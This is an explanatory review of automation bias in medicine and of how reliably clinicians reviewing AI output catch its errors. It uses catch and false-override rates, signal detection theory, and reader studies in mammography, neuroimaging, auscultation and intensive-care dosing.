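# Clinician automation bias and the reliability of human oversight of AI

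## What human review of AI is meant to do

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. Psychologists first described it in aircraft cockpits. It now matters for AI policy because many rules and safety plans depend on a person to review an AI system's output and correct its errors, and a reviewer who relies too much on the system will let those errors through. Much of the evidence on how well people do this comes from medicine.

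*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), a BMJ analysis, describes an ordinary case. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and finds a nodule that she thinks is a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious of cancer. She has to accept the flag or override it. If she accepts it and the tool is wrong, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy and perhaps unnecessary treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the tool was right, the patient's cancer goes untreated for longer and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay.

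Overriding the AI therefore takes more work than accepting its answer, even when overriding is correct. The endocrinologist may also be wrong, just as the AI may be, so she cannot simply trust her own eye. Thyroid nodules turn up in as many as half of the people who have any neck imaging, according to Clinical Thyroidology for the Public's *The AI "goalkeeper"*, and doctors differ over which ones need a biopsy. *The human variable* (2026), a commentary on a trial of AI-assisted thyroid ultrasound, attributes the uneven accuracy of these scans partly to the experience and technique of the person holding the probe.

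Two rates, measured over many cases, describe how well a clinician reviews an AI's output. Her catch rate is the share of the AI's errors that she corrects. Her false override rate is the share of the AI's correct outputs that she wrongly changes. Neither rate means much alone, because a clinician who reversed every answer from a yes-or-no tool would correct all of its errors but also make all of its correct answers wrong.

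### Review, oversight and what they are for

The endocrinologist is a human in the loop, a person who reviews an AI output before it takes effect. Human oversight is broader and covers any deliberate monitoring of an AI system by people who can intervene to reduce its risks, including people who never see an individual scan. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that an organisation has to assign this work explicitly and train people for it, and that oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms rarer or less severe. Signing every report does not by itself meet that standard.

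Their framework has at least three layers of oversight. In real time, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. At the systemic layer, a developer watches the tool's results across many patients and retrains it if its accuracy drifts. At the compliance layer, a hospital officer enforces regulations and contracts. The line between doing the task and overseeing it can be unclear, though. In the framework's worked example, an AI that looks for bleeding in head CT scans, the radiologist who reads the AI's flags is part of the task, and the overseer is a senior radiologist who audits the decisions afterwards. The thyroid case has no senior colleague, and the endocrinologist makes the diagnosis and supervises the tool in the same few minutes, between other patients. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a law article, observes that regulators and hospitals can do some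 of the work of governing these tools, but that much of it still falls to the individual provider.

What the person is supposed to achieve there varies. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims, each more demanding than the one before.

Handover means that a human takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. If the thyroid tool cannot read a blurred scan, the endocrinologist reads it herself. She needs to know that the tool cannot read the scan and be able to read it without the tool's help.

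Error detection requires the reviewer to recognise an inadequate output and decide whether to override it. This is harder, because a wrong flag can look the same as a right one. Her success depends on how detectable the error is, her ability, and whether she can act effectively once she has seen it.

Synergy requires the clinician to intervene on wrong outputs and leave right ones alone often enough that she and the AI together do better than either would separately. Clinicians with a good tool often do better than clinicians without one, but this is weak evidence of synergy because they could manage it by copying the tool. Only a comparison with the AI working alone shows whether the clinician adds anything. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to them,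 so synergy cannot be assumed. Those tasks resemble licensing examinations and leave out much of what doctors do, so the result does not settle who should run a clinic.

If a rule relies on human review as a safeguard, reviewers must at least be able to detect the AI's errors. A hospital that buys a tool to raise its average accuracy may accept less. The two purposes are easy to confuse when a trial reports only that clinicians did better with AI than without it, which doesn't show whether they caught the AI's errors.

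Review can also fail for reasons other than the reviewer's psychology. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who argue that a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. The endocrinologist has the authority but little time, and she may not know how the tool works. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when such conditions are missing, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do so. Automation bias can arise even when all four conditions are met.

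### Automation bias and what it is not

In *Automation Bias*, a study of airline-style cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues used the term for errors people make when automated cues become a mental shortcut, or "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People stop looking for other evidence, or give it too little weight, because the machine has already supplied an answer.

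The errors come in two kinds. An error of commission is following automated advice that is wrong, as when the endocrinologist sends a harmless cyst for biopsy because the tool flagged it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it, as when she passes over a cancerous nodule that the tool left unmarked. Prescribing software carries the same risk, because a doctor who expects an alert about dangerous drug combinations may take the absence of an alert as a sign that the prescription is safe. Hospitals install such software as an additional defence against mistakes, but Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, point out that it can end up replacing the clinician's own error detection, which leaves one check instead of two.

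Errors of commission can occur without bias. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the thyroid tool classifies 94 nodules in 100 correctly, that the endocrinologist working alone gets 80 right, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about roughly 24 nodules, and the tool will be right about 19 of those. If she knows nothing more about the disputed cases, the sensible policy is to defer to the tool every time, but her catch rate would then be zero. Even for a perfectly rational reviewer, justified trust in a good tool can conflict with being a useful safeguard against its errors.

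Clinicians reviewing an AI's advice usually have other evidence to consider. They can look at a nodule again, for example, or ask about the patient's history. Automation bias is a failure to seek such evidence or give it enough weight. Demonstrating it clearly requires an experiment in which the other evidence is plainly better than the AI's advice.

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on work done with the psychologist Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates carried out simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. Some of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the other instruments were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave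 a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Justified trust cannot explain this, because the correct reading was on the screen in front of them and they knew which source to believe.

The students over-relied on the aid even though they underrated it, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. This is a reason to be cautious about a reviewer's own assurance that she treats the AI's output sceptically. The aid still helped overall, as students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for those without it. An evaluation based only on the total would have correctly shown an improvement but missed the new errors that came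 with the aid.

The participants were students working at a desk, with no passengers or careers at stake, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how large it would be among professionals. But the experiment establishes that the tendency exists and that it can occur even when average performance improves.

People also trust algorithms too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that forecasters often choose a human forecaster over a statistical algorithm that predicts better. They become especially averse to the algorithm after watching it perform, even when they see it beat the human. They lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. An endocrinologist who has seen the tool raise one absurd alarm may then dismiss sound ones.

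Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, treat over-reliance and under-reliance as two forms of miscalibrated trust. From earlier work on automation they take the goal of appropriate reliance, which means using the system when its information is accurate and not otherwise. This works as a definition but gives a clinician almost no guidance, since she would already need to know which outputs are accurate. By this standard, a general warning to distrust the AI is also a doubtful remedy, because it may raise both the catch rate and the false override rate.

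Deskilling is a decline in how well a person does a task without AI after regularly using automation, so researchers have to take the tool away to detect it. Automation bias, by contrast, affects what a person does while the tool is running, and it can appear on the first day in someone whose skills are intact. The two can reinforce each other, because a clinician who has become worse at reading scans on her own is less able to question a wrong flag.

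### Where the idea came from

Concern about relying on people to oversee automation predates the term "automation bias". Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about process plants and flight decks, where engineers had automated normal operation and left a human operator to monitor it and step in when something went wrong. She noticed that designers gave people this role for a poor reason. They considered operators unreliable, so they automated whatever they could and left people the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate.

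Bainbridge's most serious irony concerned monitoring. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working well. Nobody can check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, because it weighs more factors, more quickly and by more precise criteria than a person can. The operator can at most judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge asked what standard the operator could use for this, if the plant uses a computer because human judgement was not good enough. She called the task impossible. She also saw that skills fade without practice, and suspected that the automated plants of her day were relying on the experience of people who had once run them by hand.

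Bainbridge's argument had support from scattered studies, and cockpit research in the 1990s tested part of it experimentally. Mosier and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights in which they could make both omission and commission errors. Making some pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference. In a related abstract, *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported that people who felt accountable of their own accord verified the automation more and made fewer errors. A sense of responsibility may make people check, or careful people may both check more and feel more responsible. Either way, the finding offers little support for the hope that assigning liability to a reviewer will produce vigilance.

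Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) brought the subject into medicine with *Automation bias*, a systematic review centred on clinical decision support, the software that advises clinicians on diagnosis and treatment. Most studies found that such software improves performance overall, but the reviewers judged that people often failed to recognise that it also introduces new errors. Skitka's flight experiment showed the same pattern.

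### The question, and why medicine can help answer it

Clinicians ought to be good reviewers because they train for years, answer professionally and legally for their decisions, and in many cases can examine the evidence themselves. If they often fail to catch an AI's errors, there is less reason for a rule or a safety plan to assume that reviewers in general will catch them. The same assumption is made when a caseworker signs off automated benefit decisions, or when an engineer approves code from a model that programs better than he does. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, links over-reliance on AI and autonomous systems to harms that range from false legal accusations to deaths.

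*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026), a Lancet viewpoint, argues that human-in-the-loop review works more as symbolic reassurance than as real protection. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, an article on liability for medical AI, treats automation bias as quite common in medical decisions and as something hospitals can reduce but not reliably remove. Both may be right, but whether review is mostly symbolic depends on how many errors get through. A plan that depends on review therefore needs an estimate of that number and some idea of what affects it.

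Medicine is a good place to study how reliably people catch AI errors, though it differs from other work. Reviewing medical cases takes skill, so researchers can compare novices with specialists to see how far expertise helps. They can also often verify outcomes. A biopsy can show whether a nodule was cancerous, for example, though a mistake about a nodule that a clinician leaves alone may take years to surface. Researchers can also run reader studies, in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of cases under controlled conditions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review, describes one in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The experimenters had written the suggestions themselves and knew which twelve were wrong. In an ordinary clinic, nobody has such a list while the work is going on, so nobody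 can count the errors that a reviewer lets through.

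## How much protection a reviewer adds

How much a reviewer helps depends on her catch rate, her false override rate and how often the AI is wrong. Write $a$ for the share of cases that the AI gets wrong, $c$ for the catch rate and $f$ for the false override rate. Some wrong answers remain after review because she let an AI error through, and these make up $a(1-c)$ of all cases. Others are correct answers that she changed, and these make up $(1-a)f$. The error rate of the AI and the reviewer together is therefore

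$$a(1-c) + (1-a)f$$

This applies to a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to biopsy a nodule, where changing a wrong answer always makes it right. If there are five possible diagnoses, a reviewer can spot a wrong one and replace it with another wrong one.

The AI working alone has an error rate of $a$. A reviewer lowers that rate only if she corrects more answers than she spoils, which requires $a \cdot c > (1-a) \cdot f$, where $c$ is the share of the AI's wrong answers she corrects and $f$ is the share of its right answers she spoils.

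Suppose a hypothetical thyroid tool misclassifies 10% of nodules, and the endocrinologist reviewing its answers catches half of its errors but wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases, she corrects 50 of the 100 errors and changes 45 of the 900 correct answers to wrong ones. That leaves 95 errors, so her review lowers the error rate only from 10% to 9.5%.

Suppose the hospital then buys a better tool, which is wrong only 2% of the time, and she reviews it exactly as before. She corrects 10 of its 20 errors and wrongly overrides 49 of its 980 correct answers. The joint error rate is 5.9%, almost three times the tool's error rate alone. At that catch rate, review would help only if her false override rate were below about 1%. Even if she caught every error, her false overrides would keep the joint error rate at 4.9%.

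The hospital might not notice, because its overall error rate has fallen from 9.5% to 5.9% since last year. This reviewer is useful only when the AI is wrong more than about 9% of the time, so she can start to do more harm than good as the AI improves, even if her own performance doesn't change. The example probably overstates her usefulness by holding her catch rate fixed, since *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets.

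In an experiment with heart sounds, human review made a good AI's results worse. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI's recommendations. In the first block of ten recordings, the AI classified nine correctly, but the participants were right only 81.45% of the time on average. The formula gives a range for how often they rejected good advice. They must have answered wrongly on about 9.5% of the recordings that the AI got right if they caught none of its errors, and on about 21% if they caught all of them.

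The researchers then made the AI worse, until it was wrong every time. Half of the participants had answered unaided before seeing the AI's recommendations. Participants now did better than the AI but worse than those unaided answers. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight might count as successful if the clinician and AI together do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the clinician alone. These participants did worse than the AI when it was reliable, and worse than the unaided answers when it wasn't. Almost half of them reported no professional experience, so the exact figures may not hold for cardiologists.

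### When one mistake costs more than the other

Counting wrong answers treats them all as equally bad. It also overlooks that a reviewer corrects the results of some patients and introduces errors into the results of others. In *Computer Aided Detection*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues describe the task for designers of these detection tools as balancing potential gain for some patients against damage to others.

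Suppose an uncorrected AI error does harm $L$ and a wrong override does harm $W$. Review is then worthwhile if $a \cdot c \cdot L$ is greater than $(1-a) \cdot f \cdot W$. With the 2% tool, the endocrinologist corrected 10 wrong answers and spoiled 49 correct ones, so review is worthwhile if an uncorrected error does more than 4.9 times as much harm as a wrong override. If it does ten times as much, she prevents 100 units of harm and causes 49, even though review nearly triples the number of wrong answers. With the 10% tool, she corrected 50 and spoiled 45, so review does net harm if a wrong override is more than about 11% more harmful than an uncorrected error.

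In the thyroid clinic, whether an uncorrected AI error is worse than a wrong override depends on the tool's output. If the tool wrongly flags a cyst, accepting the flag leads to a needless biopsy, while overriding a correct flag leads to a missed cancer. With an all-clear, accepting a wrong result means a missed cancer, and overriding a correct one means a needless biopsy. An endocrinologist who cares most about missed cancers should therefore be slow to overturn a flag and quick to question an all-clear. A hospital should check the condition separately for flagged and unflagged nodules, since pooled rates would hide whether she does this.

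Review also takes time, which is not justified if an AI's errors are rare enough. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates how much evidence is needed to decide this, using an experiment in which one AI model reviewed briefs drafted by another. If skipping review is acceptable below a break-even error rate $q$, it takes roughly $3/q$ consecutive error-free outputs to be 95% confident that the AI's rate is lower. (If the true rate were $q$, a run that long would happen only about one time in twenty.) The break-even rate in that experiment was 4.5%, which requires about 67 error-free audits. The drafting model produced 140 error-free briefs, but *Counting the Bandages* acknowledges that treating them as independent is generous, because they came from only 20 sets of material. A clinic with a break-even rate of 0.1% would need about 3,000 error-free audits, each checked against a trustworthy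 answer.

### Why the two error rates cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the tool's error rate by the reviewer's gives the rate at which both are wrong only if their errors are independent. If the tool misjudges 10% of nodules and the endocrinologist working alone misjudges 20%, both would misjudge only 2% under that assumption, and the pair would appear five times safer than the tool.

Even if their mistakes were independent, the pair's error rate would fall to 2% only if she settled every disagreement correctly. They would both be wrong about 2% of nodules and disagree about another 26%.

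Multiplying miss rates is more justified when only one of the two checkers has to notice a problem. Older computer aids for mammography worked on this principle. They marked suspicious features on a breast X-ray, and a human reader decided whether to recall the patient for more tests. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models how often such a pair misses a cancer. In its "parallel" model, the reader examines the film alone, then looks at the computer's marks and considers anything she overlooked. A cancer goes undetected only if both miss it. The reader must still decide, without the computer's help, whether each feature is dangerous, so the product of the two miss rates covers detection but not that decision.

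Multiplying the two miss rates is also likely to underestimate how many cancers both miss, because people and algorithms often struggle with the same films. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that 80% of cancers are easy, and that the computer misses 5% of these and the reader 10%. The other 20% are hard, and the computer misses 30% of them and the reader 60%. Overall, the computer misses 10% and the reader 20%, so multiplying gives 2%. But the easy cancers that both miss make up 0.4% of all cancers, and the hard ones 3.6%. The total is 4%, twice the product, even though neither has influenced the other.

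Strigini and colleagues express the gap as a covariance, which measures how much the two miss rates rise and fall together from case to case. The covariance can also be negative, and designers should aim for that. An algorithm that is especially good at detecting the cancers people most often miss could be very useful even if it were mediocre on the rest.

The reader may not keep her judgement separate from the computer's either, since nothing in the clinic forces her to finish her own reading before she looks at the marks. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 lay people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. People who saw an AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than people without AI, but were no better at telling real themes from false ones. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, so comparing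 scores would have missed the change. Prior knowledge of the task made people more accurate but did not protect them from this shift.

It is reasonable for a tool to have some influence on a clinician's judgment. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) points out that a person with a useful warning system should demand less evidence of a problem when it gives an alert and more when it stays silent. A clinician who reasons well will therefore make different mistakes with the tool than without it, so her unaided error rate is the wrong number for estimating how much protection she adds, whether or not the tool gives an alert.

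For this reason Strigini and colleagues prefer a "sequential" model, which makes no assumption about how the computer affects the reader. It needs only the chance that she misses a cancer when the computer has marked it and the chance that she misses it when the computer has not. This is the formula at the start of this section, applied to patients who have cancer. Her miss rate when the computer fails is $1-c$, and her miss rate when it succeeds is $f$. The model also keeps easy and difficult cases apart. Their worked example uses these values, which do not describe any actual product but which they consider realistic in size:

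| Type of cancer | Share of cancers in the clinic | Computer fails to mark it | Reader misses it when unmarked | Reader misses it when marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% |

Together the reader and the computer miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the computer's failures on easy cancers by 90% would lower the joint miss rate only to 18.7%, even though nine in ten cancers are easy, because the reader does nearly as well on these without the computer's mark. The same improvement on difficult cancers would lower the rate to 17.1%.

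Even if the computer marked every cancer, it and the reader together would still miss 16.6% of them, because the reader dismisses some marked cancers. Only a change in how she responds to the marks can lower the rate further. A hospital that spends its whole budget on a better algorithm may therefore gain very little.

Her miss rates with and without a mark may differ because she relies on the computer, or because the "difficult" cancers include some very hard ones that both she and the computer miss. Separating these explanations takes an experiment in which the same people read the same films with and without the aid. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) reanalysed such an experiment, with 50 readers and 180 mammograms. The computer helped the readers who were worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue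 and hindered those who were better at it. A catch rate therefore applies only to a particular person using a particular tool, and a hospital can't assume that its best reader will also be its best reviewer.

### Spotting errors and being willing to intervene

The break-even condition implies that a reviewer should raise her catch rate and lower her false override rate, but she usually can't choose the two separately. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) explain why in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions made on uncertain evidence.

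In a simple model, the endocrinologist feels some degree of suspicion about every AI output and overrides it when her suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs tend to look more suspicious than right ones, but the two overlap. Her sensitivity is how well her suspicion separates wrong outputs from right ones. Her response bias is where she sets the threshold, and so how willing she is to intervene. With a lower threshold, she catches more errors but also overrides more correct outputs.

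In the standard version of the theory, suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, and sensitivity is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. It equals $z(c) - z(f)$, where $z$ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. The hypothetical endocrinologist, who catches 50% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of correct answers, has a sensitivity of about 1.64. The table below shows what happens when she moves her threshold but her sensitivity stays the same.

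| Willingness to override | Catch rate | False override rate | Joint error if the AI is wrong 10% of the time | Joint error if the AI is wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 1.5% | 8.4% | 2.9% |
| As before | 50% | 5% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| High | 80% | 21% | 21.0% | 21.1% |

If the hospital tells her to be more sceptical and she overrides the AI more readily, she might catch 80% of its errors. This would look like a great success in an audit of only the AI's mistakes, but the joint error rate would more than double. Telling her to distrust the tool doesn't tell her which outputs are wrong, so it changes her threshold but not her sensitivity. The instruction might prompt her to scan the nodule again, which could raise her sensitivity, but the improvement would come from the second scan.

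The same ambiguity affects experiments on warnings. Vicente and Matute (2026) found in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* that people who had read a warning about AI errors followed fewer incorrect suggestions in a simulated diagnosis task. They may have become better at recognising errors or just more likely to reject any suggestion. Only the rate at which they rejected correct suggestions can distinguish these explanations.

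With the 10% tool, the invented endocrinologist gets close to her lowest possible error rate by overriding less often, at roughly the 30% catch rate in the table. With the 2% tool, she does best by overriding almost nothing, which is close to rubber-stamping. She would catch about 6% of its errors, and the joint error rate would be about 1.95%, against 2% for the tool alone. Overriding more often would add errors, but it can be justified when some mistakes do more harm than others. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the standard result that the best threshold for overriding depends on how common the problem is, how well the person can tell when it is present and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

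Raising her sensitivity would help more. If she caught 80% of the errors and still overrode only 5% of correct answers, the joint error rate with the tool that errs 10% of the time would fall to 6.5%. She would need better evidence or greater skill to tell wrong outputs from right ones that well.

### Finding out whether review helps

A hospital can measure its reviewers' catch rates and false override rates only by testing people as they oversee the system and recording what they catch and what they wrongly change. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare such tests with checklists, which can confirm that the reviewer has had training and that the system has a stop button but can't measure either rate. The tests are expensive and may not carry over from one setting to another. Scoring them also requires knowing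 the right answers, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that these are difficult or impossible to establish for many decisions.

A hospital with a good estimate of the tool's error rate on its own patients can sometimes detect harmful review just by counting how often clinicians override. Correct overrides can't outnumber the tool's errors, so if clinicians override more than twice as often as the tool is wrong, over half of their overrides must be mistakes, and review adds more errors than it removes. The invented endocrinologist overrides 5.9% of outputs from the tool with a 2% error rate, which is above the 4% limit. A rate below the limit doesn't show that review helps, because a reviewer who overrides rarely may still be overriding the wrong cases.

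## What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

In medical experiments that plant errors in an AI's output, the share of errors that clinicians catch varies widely. Radiologists with little experience corrected about a fifth of an AI's wrong suggestions in one experiment, while intensive-care physicians in another stopped more than four-fifths of the dangerous doses an AI recommended. Experience explains some of the gap, but how easily the clinicians could tell that the advice was wrong probably explains more.

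### Following a wrong suggestion

The lower figure comes from the mammography experiment with invented AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked the 27 radiologists to rate each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The supposed AI suggested the correct category for all of the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust it. It suggested a wrong category for 12 of the other 40.

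| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Overall error rate on the 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

The last column comes from the joint-error formula in the previous section, on the assumption that the published accuracy on right suggestions holds for the 28 in this set. The simulated AI was wrong on 30% of the 40 mammograms, so all but the very experienced radiologists would have done better by copying it. The inexperienced radiologists corrected about a fifth of the wrong suggestions, but they also gave wrong ratings on about a fifth of the right ones, which were more than twice as common. The very experienced group made about half an error fewer than the AI over the 40 mammograms, which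 means little with only five people in the group.

The figures of about 80% are the radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was correct, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the study did not measure their accuracy without AI, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder than the rest. But difficulty alone would not explain why the mistakes tended towards the AI's answer. When the AI suggested too high a category, the researchers' measure of bias averaged 4.0 among inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 among moderately experienced ones and 1.2 among very experienced ones.

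In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans for aneurysms, once with an AI's annotations and once without. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature of the blood vessels as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Among moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and among very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Each group had only about three people, so the very experienced readers' results may not be typical. The change among the inexperienced readers is harder to dismiss, because they read the same scans both times.

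Real AI failures seem to have a similar effect to invented ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) studied 94 student and qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. They used an AI that had done well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations from a hospital. Human reviewers ought to catch this kind of deterioration. The AI's feedback generally improved the participants' accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong. It also failed to help students when there was an abnormality to find.

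None of these figures measures harm to patients. The experiment required an exact BI-RADS match, so a radiologist who chose "negative" when the reference category was "benign" counted as wrong, even though both ratings send the woman back to routine screening. A radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but picked another wrong category also counted as wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that inexperienced radiologists followed 80% of the bad advice.

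An audit that checks only how clinicians categorize images can also miss harm caused by the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists chose both a BI-RADS category and a plan for the patient. When the AI's estimate of the patient's risk was wrong, the trainees' categories did not get significantly worse, but their plans did. Even when they had identified the right category, they changed the plan to follow the AI 19.4% of the time.

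### Missing what the AI did not mark

When an AI misses a cancer, it gives the reader nothing to disagree with. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affected ten mammogram readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 examinations without AI while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read the same 60 with a commercial AI that marks suspicious regions and scores each one from 0 to 100. The researchers chose the set to include 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 cancer-free examinations on which it marked something.

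For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% when they read alone and 39% when they read with the AI, or roughly ten cancers against five or six. With the AI, the readers therefore missed cancers that they had been able to find without it. They all read unaided first, so something else may have changed between the two rounds, but familiarity with the images should, if anything, have helped them the second time.

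The AI's false marks did no such damage. On the cancer-free examinations it had wrongly marked, median specificity (the share that readers correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39% with the AI, when it should have fallen if readers were simply following the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, on which the AI placed three marks, scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something as a reason to recall the woman for tests when they read it without the AI, but only two did with the AI. A low score may have reassured readers who had already found the same area suspicious.

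Alternatively, the readers may simply have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round, in which case they missed some of the cancers for the same reason they raised fewer false alarms. The researchers chose many of the cases because the AI had got them wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether a screening programme should accept that trade-off. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, another eye-tracking study, used 150 examinations, half of them with cancer, and found that readers were better overall at telling which ones had cancer when they had AI. Even with that overall improvement, readers can still miss cancers that the AI overlooks and that they would have found without it.

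The eye-tracking offers a partial explanation. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations a second, down from 0.47 without AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' view that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area, and so left cancers undetected. But the fixation rate fell by only about 6%, while detection fell by almost half, so less searching is unlikely to be the whole cause. A reader can also look directly at a cancer and dismiss it because the AI has not marked it.

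AuntMinnie calls this a pilot study, and the numbers could change considerably with more than ten readers. Hall adds that the researchers used one company's software and that the readers had little experience working with AI. With more experience, readers might learn where the tool fails, but they might also trust it more. Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an accompanying editorial, warns that people used to a good AI could overlook a change in its performance after a software update. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

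Taib and colleagues recommend that vendors give priority to reducing missed cancers, but they warn against doing so by having the AI add more marks, even if readers are better at dismissing false marks than at noticing missing ones. Median reading time was 25 seconds for examinations with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more.

### Dangerous advice that clinicians usually stop

The highest catch rate comes from a simulated ward round. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive-care physicians in a room with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the physician chose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw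 an AI's recommendation and could change the doses. The researchers had invented the recommendations and made two of the six unsafe. Finally, they asked whether the physician would stop the recommendation if it were about to go to the patient automatically.

The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts physicians who let the recommendation through and asked for a senior opinion. Festor and colleagues reasonably expect that a senior doctor would usually have rejected it, but the experiment did not test this, and on a real ward a senior doctor would have to be available.

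Several features of the experiment made the errors easy to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, such as a sharp increase in the blood-pressure drug for a patient whose pressure was already high and whose heart valves leaked. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the catch rate. The physicians were under no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively. They had also just committed to a dose of their own, so an extreme recommendation would stand out.

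The researchers had good reason to make the errors extreme, because nobody knows the best dose for a given patient with sepsis. The physicians' own first prescriptions varied widely even though they all had the same patient information. A moderately bad recommendation would have fallen within the range of ordinary practice, so neither the physicians nor the researchers could have confidently called it an error. The 83% is therefore the rate at which physicians caught errors that hardly any specialist would defend.

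The physicians seem to have spotted these errors without investigating them. The 19 whose eye movements the researchers could record fixated more on the AI's screen when its recommendation was unsafe (960 fixations on average, against 700 when it was safe), but did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the AI's explanations. They may have seen at once that the dose was far from their own and needed no further evidence. Comparing doses this way can catch a tenfold overdose, but not an error that only the patient's notes could reveal.

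The physicians' vigilance also led them to stop safe recommendations. If an AI recommended an unsafe dose in 2% of cases and physicians kept to these rates, they would stop about 17 safe recommendations for every unsafe one. In intensive care that could well be worthwhile, because stopping a safe recommendation usually leaves the patient on a dose the physician chose, while a large overdose can kill. Stopping so many safe recommendations would be much harder to justify for a tool whose errors do less harm.

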